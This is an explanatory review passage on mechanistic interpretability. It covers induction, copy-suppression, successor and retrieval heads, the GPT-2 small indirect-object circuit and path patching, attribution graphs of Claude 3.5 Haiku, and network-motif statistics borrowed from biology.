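Researchers have since studied induction in small transformers trained on artificial sequences, often generated by Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If B has followed A twice in a sequence and C has followed it once, a natural estimate of the probabilities after another A is 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. An induction head can compute this estimate by dividing its attention equally among the three states that followed A, and researchers call such a head a statistical induction head. According to *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers trained on such sequences first treat all states as equally likely, then predict from the frequencies of single states, and finally switch abruptly to the statistical induction head.

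This head can be wired differently from the two-head template. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers, with attention and MLP layers, on chains with ten states. They traced the circuits by ablating one connection at a time and measuring the change in the model's prediction. As in the template, the first attention layer reads the previous state, and the second finds the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. But the second attention layer gets its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP layer. A simplified version of the network without MLP layers learned the same computation, so induction does not require this route through the MLP layer.

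The composition measure of Elhage and colleagues multiplies the matrices of two heads directly, so it leaves out any route through an MLP layer. A researcher who used only this measure to search a model's weights for induction heads could underestimate the connection between two heads that together perform induction.

The same architecture can also develop a quite different motif. When training included fewer than about 94 chains, the network learned to recognise which of them had produced a sequence. The first attention layer again read the previous state, and the first MLP layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer spread its attention widely and averaged the codes, and the second MLP layer used this average and the current state to predict the next one. In symbols,

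φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ),

where sᵢ is the state at position i, λ is the encoding, φₙ is the average and ψ is the decoding step. The first MLP layer is essential here. An average of linear codes would record how often each state occurs but lose the information about which state follows which.

Gibson and colleagues call this motif a task recognition head, although it involves both attention layers and both MLP layers. They confirmed their account with activation patching. When they inserted the average from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, the network predicted according to the first chain. With an intermediate number of chains, from about 94 to an estimated 7,000, a network first formed an induction head and later switched to task recognition.

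Under some conditions, a task recognition head can also predict sequences from chains that were not in the training data. When the researchers forced the second attention layer to attend evenly, which rules out induction, networks with enough dimensions could still generalise. Good predictions on new chains are therefore not enough to identify an induction head. The experiments used tiny networks and do not show how often large language models use either mechanism.

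### Other types of head

**Duplicate-token heads** attend from a token to earlier copies of the same token and write information about the repetition, including the earlier copy's position. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified them by their attention patterns while tracing how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. The earlier head in GPT-2's position-based induction mechanism attends in the same way.

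**Copy-suppression heads** lower the probability of repeating a word. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love". The head's query carries this prediction, so the head attends to "love" in the text and reduces its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Earlier researchers had found such heads in narrow tasks, where they seemed to make wrong answers more likely. McDougall and colleagues examined the head's weights and its behaviour on ordinary text, and their account of copy suppression explained 76.9% of its effect. The same mechanism can also make a network compensate when a copying head is ablated, because the suppression head then has nothing left to suppress.

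Elhage and colleagues describe heads with strongly negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to the current token. They suggest these heads may clear information from the residual stream to make room for more. So a negative OV circuit alone does not identify copy suppression, which also requires the head to attend to a token that the model is about to repeat.

**Successor heads** read an item from an ordered series and raise the logit of the next one, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "4" after "3". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified them in *Successor Heads* by passing such tokens through each head's OV circuit and checking whether the successor received the highest logit in its series. They found successor heads in several model families, in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This test determines what a head writes when it reads "Monday", but not which contexts cause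 it to attend to "Monday".

**Retrieval heads** copy relevant information out of a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, placed a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models a question that the sentence answered. They scored each head by how often, as the model produced a token from the sentence, the head attended most strongly to that token in the text. Fewer than 5% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. When the team removed them, the models failed to recover the sentence, while removing randomly chosen other heads did little damage. An induction head finds the text to copy by matching a repeated prefix, but a retrieval head can find it even when the question and the sentence share few words.

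**First-token attention** is a resting state of many heads. A head's attention proportions must add up to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. Elhage and colleagues observed that their induction heads attend to the first token when they find no earlier copy of the current one. Suppose an induction head can attend to 20 positions, and the first token has a score of 5 while the others have a score of 0. The first token then receives about 89% of the attention. If another position matches and its score rises to 8, that position receives about 95% and the first token about 5%. The value vector at a resting position is small, so attending to it adds very little to the head's output. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues weighted their attention diagrams by the size of the value vectors.

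### What makes a head an induction head

Researchers can define a head type by its attention pattern, its weights, or its causal effect on the model's output. These definitions mostly pick out the same heads for induction heads in small attention-only models, but they can pick out different heads elsewhere.

Attention patterns are easy to record in a model of any size, but a head can attend like an induction head while copying only weakly. Olsson and colleagues found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that scored 0.85 for prefix matching (attending to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one) but only 0.20 for copying, which is judged by the head's direct effect on the logits. On text in several languages, this head attended to the word that should come next in translation, and later layers probably had to process its output further. The researchers counted it as an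 induction head because it showed both properties on repeated random tokens, as their definition requires, but they also note that the scores form a continuum. Any list of induction heads therefore depends on the chosen cut-offs.

A head's weights determine what it would do on any input, including untested ones. But they do not show which inputs occur in practice, and they are much harder to interpret once MLP layers contribute to the queries and keys. Partly for this reason, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour. Their definition also covers induction heads that use position information or an MLP layer, whose weights differ from the original template.

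Using causal effects to decide which heads belong to a motif can include too many heads or too few. Ablating the previous-token head stops induction in a two-layer model, although that head neither attends from the second A to B nor raises the logit of B. Conversely, two induction heads that perform the same function may both seem unimportant when ablated one at a time. The effect of ablation also depends on the text, since an induction head contributes little where nothing repeats.

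## How the vocabulary is used to analyse a behaviour

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these motifs to explain a real behaviour. It analyses how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The task is called indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave".

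The team generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small does roughly this. Some attention heads detect that "John" is repeated, others reduce attention to it, and a last group copies "Mary".

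### Path patching

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the team had to find out which ones directly affect one another. Ordinary activation patching can't show this, because changing one head also changes every later head that reads its output. The team therefore developed path patching, which measures the direct effect of one head on a chosen receiver, such as the queries of a later head or the final logits.

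1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered prompt with three unrelated names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the altered prompt. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, and record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the original prompt once more, inserting only the recorded value at the receiver. Let everything after it respond normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

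A large drop means the receiver depends on information from the sender. Wang and colleagues began with the logits and worked backwards, using the heads they found at each stage as the receivers for the next. The circuit is easier to follow in the order the model runs it.

### Detecting the repeated name

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads obtain similar information in two steps. First, a previous-token head marks "and" as preceded by "John", and then the induction head at the second "John" attends to "and".

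An induction head would normally raise the logit of "and" at this point. Here, later heads use its output as a signal that "John" has appeared before and as a pointer to where it occurred. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads produce this pointer.

Path patching into the values of the next group of heads identified four important senders. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) attended to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 attended to the token after it. Path patching into the keys of the induction heads then identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the previous token.

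The team also tested these heads outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model, and heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to duplicates. The two induction heads were among the top five for attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, and among the 20 heads that most raised the logit of the correct next token.

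Three weaker heads fit their labels less well. The team called 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads and 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head because their attention was more diffuse. Head 0.10 did not stand out on the random sequences. On ordinary text it attends strongly to the current token, and to an earlier copy if the token is a repeated name.

### Suppressing the repeated name

The next group, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject"), works at the final word, "to". These heads attend to the second "John", read the information that the earlier heads wrote there, and write it into the residual stream at "to". This information changes the queries of the heads that copy a name, so those heads attend less to "John".

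Path patching into the copying heads' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once made the copying heads attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from prompts with different names, different positions, or both, and measured the logit difference in each case.

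| Signal about the name | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A sum of two effects approximates all six results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, while t is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, random or inverted name. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. Both signals matter, but position matters more, so the information the heads pass on is largely a place in the sentence. Adding words at the start of the prompt hardly changed the result, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John" rather than their absolute positions.

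### Copying the remaining name

At the final "to", name mover heads attend to the earlier names and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. They mostly copy "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John". Path patching into the logits identified heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as name movers, and their average attention to the indirect object was 0.59.

To check that these heads copy names in general, the team passed names through each head's OV matrix and converted the results into logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

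Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's prediction to avoid large losses when it is wrong. The circuit also includes eight backup name movers, which matter mainly when the regular ones are missing.

| Class | Heads | Job in this task | Status in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
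| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the token after the first "John" | Known |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the repetition and its position | Known, but in a new role |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal the repetition and its position | New class |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn name movers away from "John" | New |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output | New class of copying head |
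| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logits of names | New class |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Replace missing name movers | New |

The circuit contains 26 heads (18% of the model's total), grouped into seven classes. The abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* on the ICLR website gives 28. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.1%, counting each head separately at every token position.

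All three kinds of composition occur in this circuit. Previous-token heads affect the keys of induction heads, the detection heads affect the values of S-inhibition heads, and the S-inhibition heads affect the queries of name movers. V-composition mattered little in the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, but here it conveys the information that a name is repeated.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

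Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by replacing the outputs of heads outside it with their averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit is faithful if its average logit difference is close to the full model's. The full model's was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

This test left the MLP layers intact, so its result only concerns the selection of heads. Ablating every MLP layer after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model then gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The replacement values also matter, because using zeros instead of averages gave noisy results.

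Faithfulness is not enough, because a circuit can closely match the full model while leaving out heads that the model uses. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup, negative and fuzzy ones, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit.

The completeness test detects such omissions by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model. The circuit is complete if

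|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every possible K. There are far too many sets to try them all. For random sets and for whole classes of heads, the 26-head circuit had small gaps and the 13-head circuit had much larger ones. But when the team searched for the worst sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 in the 26-head circuit, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The 13-head circuit did about equally badly in this search. One of the worst sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers could not explain why such mixed sets had this effect.

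To pass the minimality test, each head must affect the logit difference after some set of other heads has been removed. For example, with the three other S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. All 26 heads passed, but some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

The tests therefore support the main route through the circuit and show that every head in the circuit has some effect, but they do not establish that the list of heads is complete.

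### Three uses of the vocabulary

**The vocabulary supplies hypotheses to test.** When the team saw heads attending from the second "John" to the token after the first, they suspected induction. The induction motif requires a previous-token head that affects the induction head's keys, so they looked for such heads and found two. They also looked for the alternative mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had described in GPT-2, which works through the queries, but found no significant effect.

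Wang and colleagues also used the completed circuit to predict which prompts would make the model fail. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. They therefore inserted an unrelated sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a third "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

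**The vocabulary compresses a list of heads into an algorithm.** The labels reduce 26 heads to seven classes and three steps. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's errors, takes the labels "name movers" and "S-inhibition heads" from the original analysis and introduces both in only one sentence.

A short description of a circuit can also lose the mechanism. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's description of the circuit, in which S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit. In the original account, these heads mainly redirect the name movers' attention, while the negative name movers lower logits directly. The label "backup name mover" also hides variety among the eight heads it covers. Only four closely resemble regular name movers, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

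**The vocabulary lets a finding about one instance of a motif guide work on others.** Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, using GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model. After finding a similar circuit there, they studied a task where the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

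Many of the same heads were active in both tasks. But in the colour task, the inhibition heads spread their attention over all the colours, and the negative name mover was mostly inactive. Based on the earlier circuit, Merullo and colleagues forced these four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the name movers attended less to the wrong colours, as predicted. This shows that the roles found in one task predicted how the heads would interact in another, although the intervention is not a practical repair because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong.

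Transfer can also correct a label. Head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied on ordinary text. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, and 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. These cases involved many kinds of word, so the original label, which mentions only names, was too narrow.

But a label may not carry over exactly. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, whereas the one that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second mention of the subject. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cautions against assuming either that reuse will hold in a new setting or that it will fail.

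### When a label misleads

Researchers often label attention heads by scoring their attention patterns, but a head's score may not match its causal importance. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each sequence used a new random ranking of seven images and showed which image ranked higher in each neighbouring pair. The model then had to say which image ranked higher in one of these pairs, which it could do by finding the pair in the sequence and copying its label.

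Induction heads are well suited to this task, and the second layer seemed to contain several. The researchers measured each head's induction strength as its attention to the correct label minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. They then ablated the second-layer heads one at a time. Removing head 4 damaged performance most, although its induction strength was low. Removing any other head had little effect, even if its induction strength was high.

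The score was still informative about what the heads could do. When Geerts and colleagues kept only head 4 and one other second-layer head, performance rose with that other head's induction strength. Redundancy would explain both results. Suppose three induction heads each add 2 to the logit of the correct answer, and the model needs only 3 to answer correctly. Removing any one leaves 4, so the model still answers correctly, but removing all three makes it fail. Head 4 apparently had no such substitute, and the researchers suggest that it routes essential information.

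A similar mismatch appears in language models. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of some models to encourage induction. In the two smaller model sizes, with 130 and 500 million parameters, strong induction heads appeared in earlier layers. But ablating the top-scoring heads did less damage than in models trained on natural text alone. At 500 million parameters, accuracy on a set of tasks learned from examples in the prompt fell by 10.3% instead of 14.6%. Results were noisier for the smallest models, and ablating random heads in one improved accuracy by 17%.

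Causal importance also depends on the behaviour that researchers measure. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Ablating induction heads at first seemed to reduce accuracy on such tasks, but some of these heads also scored highly as function-vector heads. When the researchers left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads.

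The results differed for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the change in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did. A head can therefore matter for predicting later tokens in a long text but contribute little to learning a task from a few examples.

Calling a head an induction head is a hypothesis about its causal role, even if its attention pattern fits perfectly. To test it, researchers need to specify the behaviour, trace which later parts of the model use the head's output, and ablate the head both alone and together with its likely substitutes. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 matched and copied repeated random tokens, as expected of induction heads, but only path patching showed that the model also uses them to identify the name it should not output.

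## Patterns in attribution graphs and the counting of wiring patterns

The circuit for indirect objects consists of whole attention heads, and each head may have other functions on other texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how to trace circuits made of much smaller parts, called features, by building attribution graphs. Researchers can search these graphs for recurring patterns by eye, or count the patterns as biologists do in gene networks.

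### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues first replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations and the imitated MLP output are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k.

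JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training penalises the transcoder for deviating from the real MLP outputs and for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token.

In an 18-layer test model, the version with a transcoder chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between the original MLP outputs and the transcoder's back in as "error nodes", and keep the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though not necessarily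 by the same mechanism.

With these values fixed, features influence one another linearly. The influence of a source s on a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t),

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s → t) adds up all direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. The target's input, before its threshold, is the sum of these influences. Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. If a second feature contributes −0.5 and an error node 0.3, the target's input is 1.8, and the 0.3 has no explanation. Error nodes influence other nodes but receive no input themselves.

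A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the researchers keep only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. In one example, stricter pruning reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Its completeness score, which measures how much of the nodes' input comes from sources other than errors, fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried worked well enough.

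### The Dallas prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also has shortcuts, including a direct positive connection from the Dallas features to "Austin".

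Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When the researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The Dallas features were still present, so their shortcut was not strong enough to keep the answer at "Austin".

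The Dallas graph is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Structures that recur

After studying many graphs, Lindsey and colleagues listed the structures they kept seeing. They tested some with interventions but observed others only by inspecting the graphs.

| Structure | Description | Evidence |
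|---|---|---|
| Input, abstract and output features | Paths run from features for tokens, through features for concepts, to features that promote tokens | Inspection |
| Convergent paths and shortcuts | One feature influences another by several routes | Interventions support the Texas step, but do not isolate the shortcut |
| Default circuits | Features stay active unless others switch them off | Interventions, with some unexpected results |
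| Special tokens | The model stores information at line breaks or punctuation | Interventions in a poem |
| Long-range connections | Features directly influence much later layers | Measured path lengths, which depend on the type of transcoder |
| Smeared features | The same feature is active on several nearby tokens, with similar connections | Inspection only |
| Early attention | Most positions before the last have nodes only in early layers | Inspection only, in pruned graphs |
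| Multifaceted features | Different aspects of a feature's meaning matter in different prompts | Inspection only |
| Confidence reduction | Late features become active just before a likely token but lower its logit | Inspection only |
| "Boring" circuits | Many features only register basic facts, such as that the prompt is about numbers | Inspection only |

The default circuit uses inhibition. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it doesn't know. Features that are active in any conversation with a user excite "can't answer" features, so declining appears to be the default. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

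Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport. Inhibiting those features on the question about Jordan sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty. But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most of the interesting effects required unusually strong interventions. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

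The evidence for special tokens comes from rhyming couplets. Before the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit", its "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the preceding line break. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break.

Confidence-reduction features resemble the copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small, which also lower the logit of a likely word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but do not know the features' exact role or why they appear mainly in late layers.

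Some important motifs are missing from these graphs because of how researchers build them. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but doesn't show why attention went there. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it leaves out the matching step that defines induction. The graphs also show only active features by default. Researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, and a graph for the known person, Michael Jordan, would not have shown them on its own.

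### The feedforward loop

Lindsey and colleagues compare the convergent paths in the Dallas graph to a wiring motif from biology, the feedforward loop. It has three nodes and three connections:

X → Y, Y → Z and X → Z.

For example, X could be Dallas, Y Texas and Z Austin. The loop is coherent if the direct route and the route through Y affect Z in the same direction, and incoherent if they affect it in opposite directions. The Dallas loop is coherent because both routes promote "Austin".

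In a gene network, the loop can filter out brief signals. Kashtan, Itzkovitz and colleagues, in *Topological Generalizations of network motifs*, model a version in which gene Z needs both X and Y:

dY/dt = F(X, T_YX) − αY

dZ/dt = F(X, T_ZX) · F(Y, T_ZY) − αZ.

F is 1 if the first quantity exceeds the threshold T and 0 otherwise, and α is the rate at which the gene products decay. When X switches on, Y builds up gradually, so production of Z starts only after a delay of

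τ = −(1/α) ln(1 − T_ZY/Y_max),

where Y_max is the highest level that Y can reach. With α = 1 and a threshold at half the maximum, the delay is about 0.69. A shorter pulse of X produces no Z at all. When X switches off, however, production of Z stops immediately because Z needs both inputs.

The Dallas loop can't work as this kind of filter. An attribution graph describes a single pass through the model, in which each node has one activation that neither builds up nor decays. The loop has the same wiring as the gene circuit but lacks the delay that explains the gene circuit's function.

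### Counting patterns

Finding a feedforward loop in one graph does not establish that the pattern is unusually common. To test this in other networks, Milo and colleagues counted all 13 possible patterns of three connected nodes and all 199 patterns of four. They then compared each count with the counts in randomised versions of the same network, using the score

Z = (observed count − mean count in randomised networks) / standard deviation.

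If a network contains 40 copies of a pattern, and randomised networks contain 10 on average with a standard deviation of 3, then Z = (40 − 10)/3 = 10. To count as a motif, a pattern also had to occur at least four times with completely different nodes, and the probability of it appearing at least as often in a randomised network had to be below 0.01.

The feedforward loop met this standard in several networks that process information.

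| Network | Feedforward loops | Randomised networks | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes of *E. coli* | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Genes of yeast | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Electronic chip s15850 | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |

Milo and colleagues rounded the counts, so recalculating Z from this table gives slightly different scores. The loop was rarer than expected in food webs. The researchers acknowledge that their approach would miss patterns that are important for a network's function but not unusually common.

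A high Z does not necessarily mean a large proportional difference, because the score also grows with the size of the network. If a network four times as large had 160 copies of the pattern, compared with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6, Z would rise from 10 to 20 although the pattern would still be four times as common as expected. To compare networks of different sizes, researchers divide each score by the length of the whole list of scores:

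SP_i = Z_i / √(Σ_j Z_j²).

This "significance profile" records which patterns stand out relative to the others.

### Randomised networks as a null model

The score also depends on how researchers randomise the network, a choice called the null model. Milo and colleagues kept the number of incoming and outgoing connections at every node. Otherwise, a few nodes with many connections could make some patterns look significant. One way to keep these numbers fixed is to replace the connections A → B and C → D with A → D and C → B, and to repeat such swaps many times. When testing four-node patterns, Milo and colleagues also preserved the counts of all three-node patterns.

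These restrictions may not be enough. Winkler and Reichardt (2014), in *Node-Specific Triad Pattern Mining for Complex-Network Analysis*, warn that a network with groups of closely connected nodes can appear to have motifs simply because the randomised versions lack those groups. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* instead compares four-node patterns in *E. coli* and yeast networks with simulations from a statistical model fitted to each network.

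Attribution graphs need a null model that preserves the order of the layers, because influence runs only from earlier to later layers and the graphs therefore cannot contain cycles. The three one-way connections in a triangle of nodes can point in eight combinations of directions, of which six form feedforward loops and two form cycles. Every triangle in an attribution graph must therefore be a feedforward loop. Layer order alone would give the graph about a third more feedforward loops than a random graph with the same number of triangles but random arrow directions.

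A count of feedforward loops in an attribution graph is a count of triangles, and some triangles come from features that repeat across layers. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features on a prompt about Copenhagen. Seven features that each influenced all the later ones would form 35 feedforward loops. A cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features into features in the first layer, so the number of loops depends partly on the dictionary of features.

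### Counts in trained networks

Few peer-reviewed studies count wiring patterns in trained artificial networks. Zambra, Testolin and Maritan studied a small classifier for non-image data, with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units, in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2019; published in *Entropy* in 2020). They trained it on two artificial datasets, one organised as a branching tree and the other as four independent clusters, and used three ways of setting the initial weights.

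Every unit in this network connects to every unit in the next layer. The wiring diagram is therefore identical before and after training, and any change in the motifs must come from the weights. The feedforward loop can't occur, because its direct connection would have to skip a layer. Two four-node patterns stood out regardless of how the researchers set the initial weights, but those weights strongly affected the overall result. Six-node patterns revealed more about the effect of the data but were harder to interpret.

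The two initialisation methods that led to faster learning also gave the network more pronounced motifs at the start. Zambra and colleagues suggest that useful initial motifs may speed up learning. Since they compared only three methods, the motifs could also be a by-product of whatever made those methods faster. The study shows that researchers can apply motif statistics to a trained network, but a 65-unit network trained on easy tasks is weak evidence about language models.

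*Functional building blocks of neural networks*, a 2026 conference paper, models the 13 three-node patterns as small dynamical systems and builds different mixtures of them into recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. Some mixtures made the networks more robust, and others made them more flexible. The experiments tested motifs that researchers put into the networks, so they do not establish which motifs appear through ordinary training.

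Attribution graphs have become easier to study in bulk. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a public library for generating them on models with freely available weights. Researchers from five organisations later worked together to replicate and extend the method, and published their results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the graphs.

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 counts wiring patterns in 99 graphs from that website. The forum's automated filter rejected the post as reliant on a language model, so its figures need independent confirmation. The post reports that the feedforward loop was enriched in all 99 graphs, with an average Z of 25.7. It says the random graphs used for comparison respected the order of the layers, but also that cycles and two-way connections were rarer in the attribution graphs than in the random ones. Neither pattern can occur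 in a graph that respects the order, so neither could have been rarer than in such random graphs. The comparison may therefore have been looser than described, which could have inflated the score for feedforward loops.

### Fragments of larger structures

Even a reliable count of a wiring pattern does not show that each instance is a separate unit. In the five electronic chips that Kashtan and colleagues analysed, between 70% and 100% of feedforward loops were inside a larger five-node pattern, which belonged to a standard module that computes XOR with four logic gates. An engineer would regard the module as the unit and the three-node loops as parts of it.

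Biological networks have similar overlaps. The bi-fan is a four-node pattern in which two nodes each influence the same two targets. *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* reports that 442 overlapping arrays contained 68% of the bi-fans in a yeast gene network. Winkler and Reichardt found that feedforward loops are unevenly distributed within gene networks, so a high average score may come from only a few regions.

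Networks that share a motif can also extend it differently. Kashtan and colleagues found that feedforward loops in *E. coli* and yeast often share input and intermediate genes but have several output genes. In the worm's nervous system, the loops more often have several input neurons. Counting only three-node patterns would not reveal this difference.

### Does wiring determine function?

Biologists have long disputed how much they can infer about a circuit's function from its wiring pattern. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006), in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, used differential equations to model how five variants of the bi-fan respond to steady and pulsed inputs. They concluded that the wiring alone did not determine the bi-fan's function.

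A later study, *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015), examined the question on a much larger scale, analysing nearly 17 million three-gene circuits in a model where each gene is either on or off. It defined a circuit's function by the pattern of gene activity the circuit settles into from each starting state. Each of the 104 possible wiring patterns could perform at least 12 functions, and 93 of them could perform more than a hundred. To infer a circuit's function, a researcher would also need to know how each gene combines its inputs.

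Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that this result depends on the definition of function. They examined the same 104 patterns using two broader properties of a circuit's behaviour: how its starting states are divided among its possible outcomes, and how varied its repeating cycles can be. They found that wiring does determine fundamental properties like these. The two results are compatible because wiring can constrain a circuit's general behaviour without specifying its exact response.

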